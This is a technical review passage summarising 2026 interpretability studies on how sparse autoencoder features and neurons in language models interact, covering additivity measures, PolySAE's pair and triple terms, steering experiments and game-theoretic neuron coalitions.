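Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how additive the effects of SAE features are. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed different subsets of them, and recorded the effect on the output. They left everything else in the activation vector unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, using 256 to fit a model and 128 to test it.

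The first-order model has 17 parameters, a constant and one effect per feature. The pairwise model adds 120 pair terms. Both resemble the energy function in form, but they predict the network's response to an intervention instead of the probability of a pattern.

The additivity residual of order r, written SAR_r, is the share of the variance in the output that the best model of order r leaves unexplained. It can be small even when the interaction is substantial. Suppose the output is 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. The interaction is Δ = 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the output's variance is 1.19, and the interaction accounts for Δ²/16 = 0.06 of it. SAR₁ is therefore about 5%, even though the joint effect is 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects.

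The main comparisons covered six behaviours, such as subject-verb agreement and recalling facts, in each of three language models, giving 18 settings. Single effects already predicted the outputs well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual outputs on the test subsets, a measure Ma and colleagues call rank fidelity. Adding pair terms improved it in all 18 settings and raised the average to 0.996. Adding the same number of randomly chosen three-feature terms did worse than adding pair terms in every setting, so the gain didn't come just from having more parameters.

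They also tested whether additivity is special to SAE features. For each prompt, they rotated the 16 contributions into other directions with the same span and sum. The SAE's own directions had a lower SAR₁ than the rotated ones in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, SAR₁ was 0.02 for the SAE's directions and 0.12 for the rotated ones.

Pairs mattered much more for steering, where researchers add feature directions to change a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features in Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Adding pair terms raised rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779 and cut the estimated residual, the share of variance in held-out combinations left unexplained, from 0.64 to 0.39. Some of the remaining residual is probably fitting error, because the pairwise model estimates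 137 numbers from 512 combinations, but interactions among three or more features may account for much of the rest. Results differed between subject areas.

None of this tests coupling-based groups, since the features were either the most active ones or came from a published list. To test such groups with this method, researchers could measure Δ for pairs within a group and for cross-group pairs that fire together just as often, and see whether the within-group pairs interact more.

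### Interactions that don't follow co-occurrence

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, built interactions into the SAE itself. To the usual sum of one direction per active feature, PolySAE adds further directions for pairs and triples:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i + λ₂ Σ f_i f_j d_ij + λ₃ Σ f_i f_j f_k d_ijk

PolySAE builds the directions for all pairs from a small set of shared components, because learning a separate one for each pair would take far too many parameters. This adds about 3% to the SAE's size for GPT-2 Small.

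The researchers then asked whether the learned interactions merely reflect which features fire together. For each pair, they measured the size of the pair term in the decoder and counted how often the two features fired together in a million texts. These two quantities had a correlation of 0.06. In an ordinary SAE, the covariance between two features' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with joint firing.

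This supports the distinction between firing together and acting together, but the contrast is less striking than it looks from the figures. Covariance measures joint activity, so it should track joint firing closely. Raw counts also depend heavily on how common each feature is, and a fitted coupling corrects for firing rates, so it too might correlate weakly with raw counts. The relevant comparison for feature groups would be between PolySAE's interactions and fitted couplings.

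Many of the interactions seem meaningful. For example, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature interact in text about Starbucks. A language model rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs on how well they matched the combined concept, and about 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1.

Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts, with 12 prompts for each. For instance, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model name the Keystone pipeline. The target word rose in the model's ranking in 230 of 324 cases and fell in only 3. PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. This shows that training with interactions produced better individual feature directions, but not that the interaction terms themselves control the output, because the steering vector was the sum d_i + d_j, without the pair term d_ij.

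### Grouping neurons by their joint effects

The most direct alternative to coupling-based groups is to form groups from measured interactions. In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026) did this for ordinary neurons in three language models they had fine-tuned to score how well a document matches a search query. They used second derivatives to approximate Δ for each pair of neurons, because testing every pair directly would take too much computation. Δ was estimated on the score computed right after the neurons' own layer, and removing a neuron meant returning it to its state before fine-tuning.

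The groups come from a game theory method for dividing players into coalitions. Each neuron gets a list of the three partners with which it has the largest average interaction, drawn from the best of many randomly sampled groups. The algorithm finds sets of neurons whose listed partners are all inside the set, removes those sets and repeats with the remaining neurons.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared these coalitions with clusters of neurons that had similar average activations. In one task, the models estimated what share of the query's words appeared in the document. On new data, removing a coalition reduced performance by 0.11 to 0.14, while removing a cluster reduced it by 0.02 to 0.03. The coalitions' average activations also predicted the models' targets better, explaining 42% to 47% of the variance across three tasks, compared with 15% to 21% for clusters.

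A third grouping method scored each pair of features by multiplying the correlation of their activations by how much their output directions differed. Removing a group found this way reduced performance on the same task by 0.07 to 0.09. Joint activity combined with the weights therefore seems to provide some information about joint effects, though less than direct interventions do.

The comparison somewhat favours the coalitions, because the method selects neurons for their effect on the score and the test measures a closely related effect. The method also uses only pairwise interactions and puts each neuron in a single group, although many neurons contribute to several concepts. None of the alternatives was a fitted pairwise model, so it is unknown how coupling-based groups would perform in the same test.
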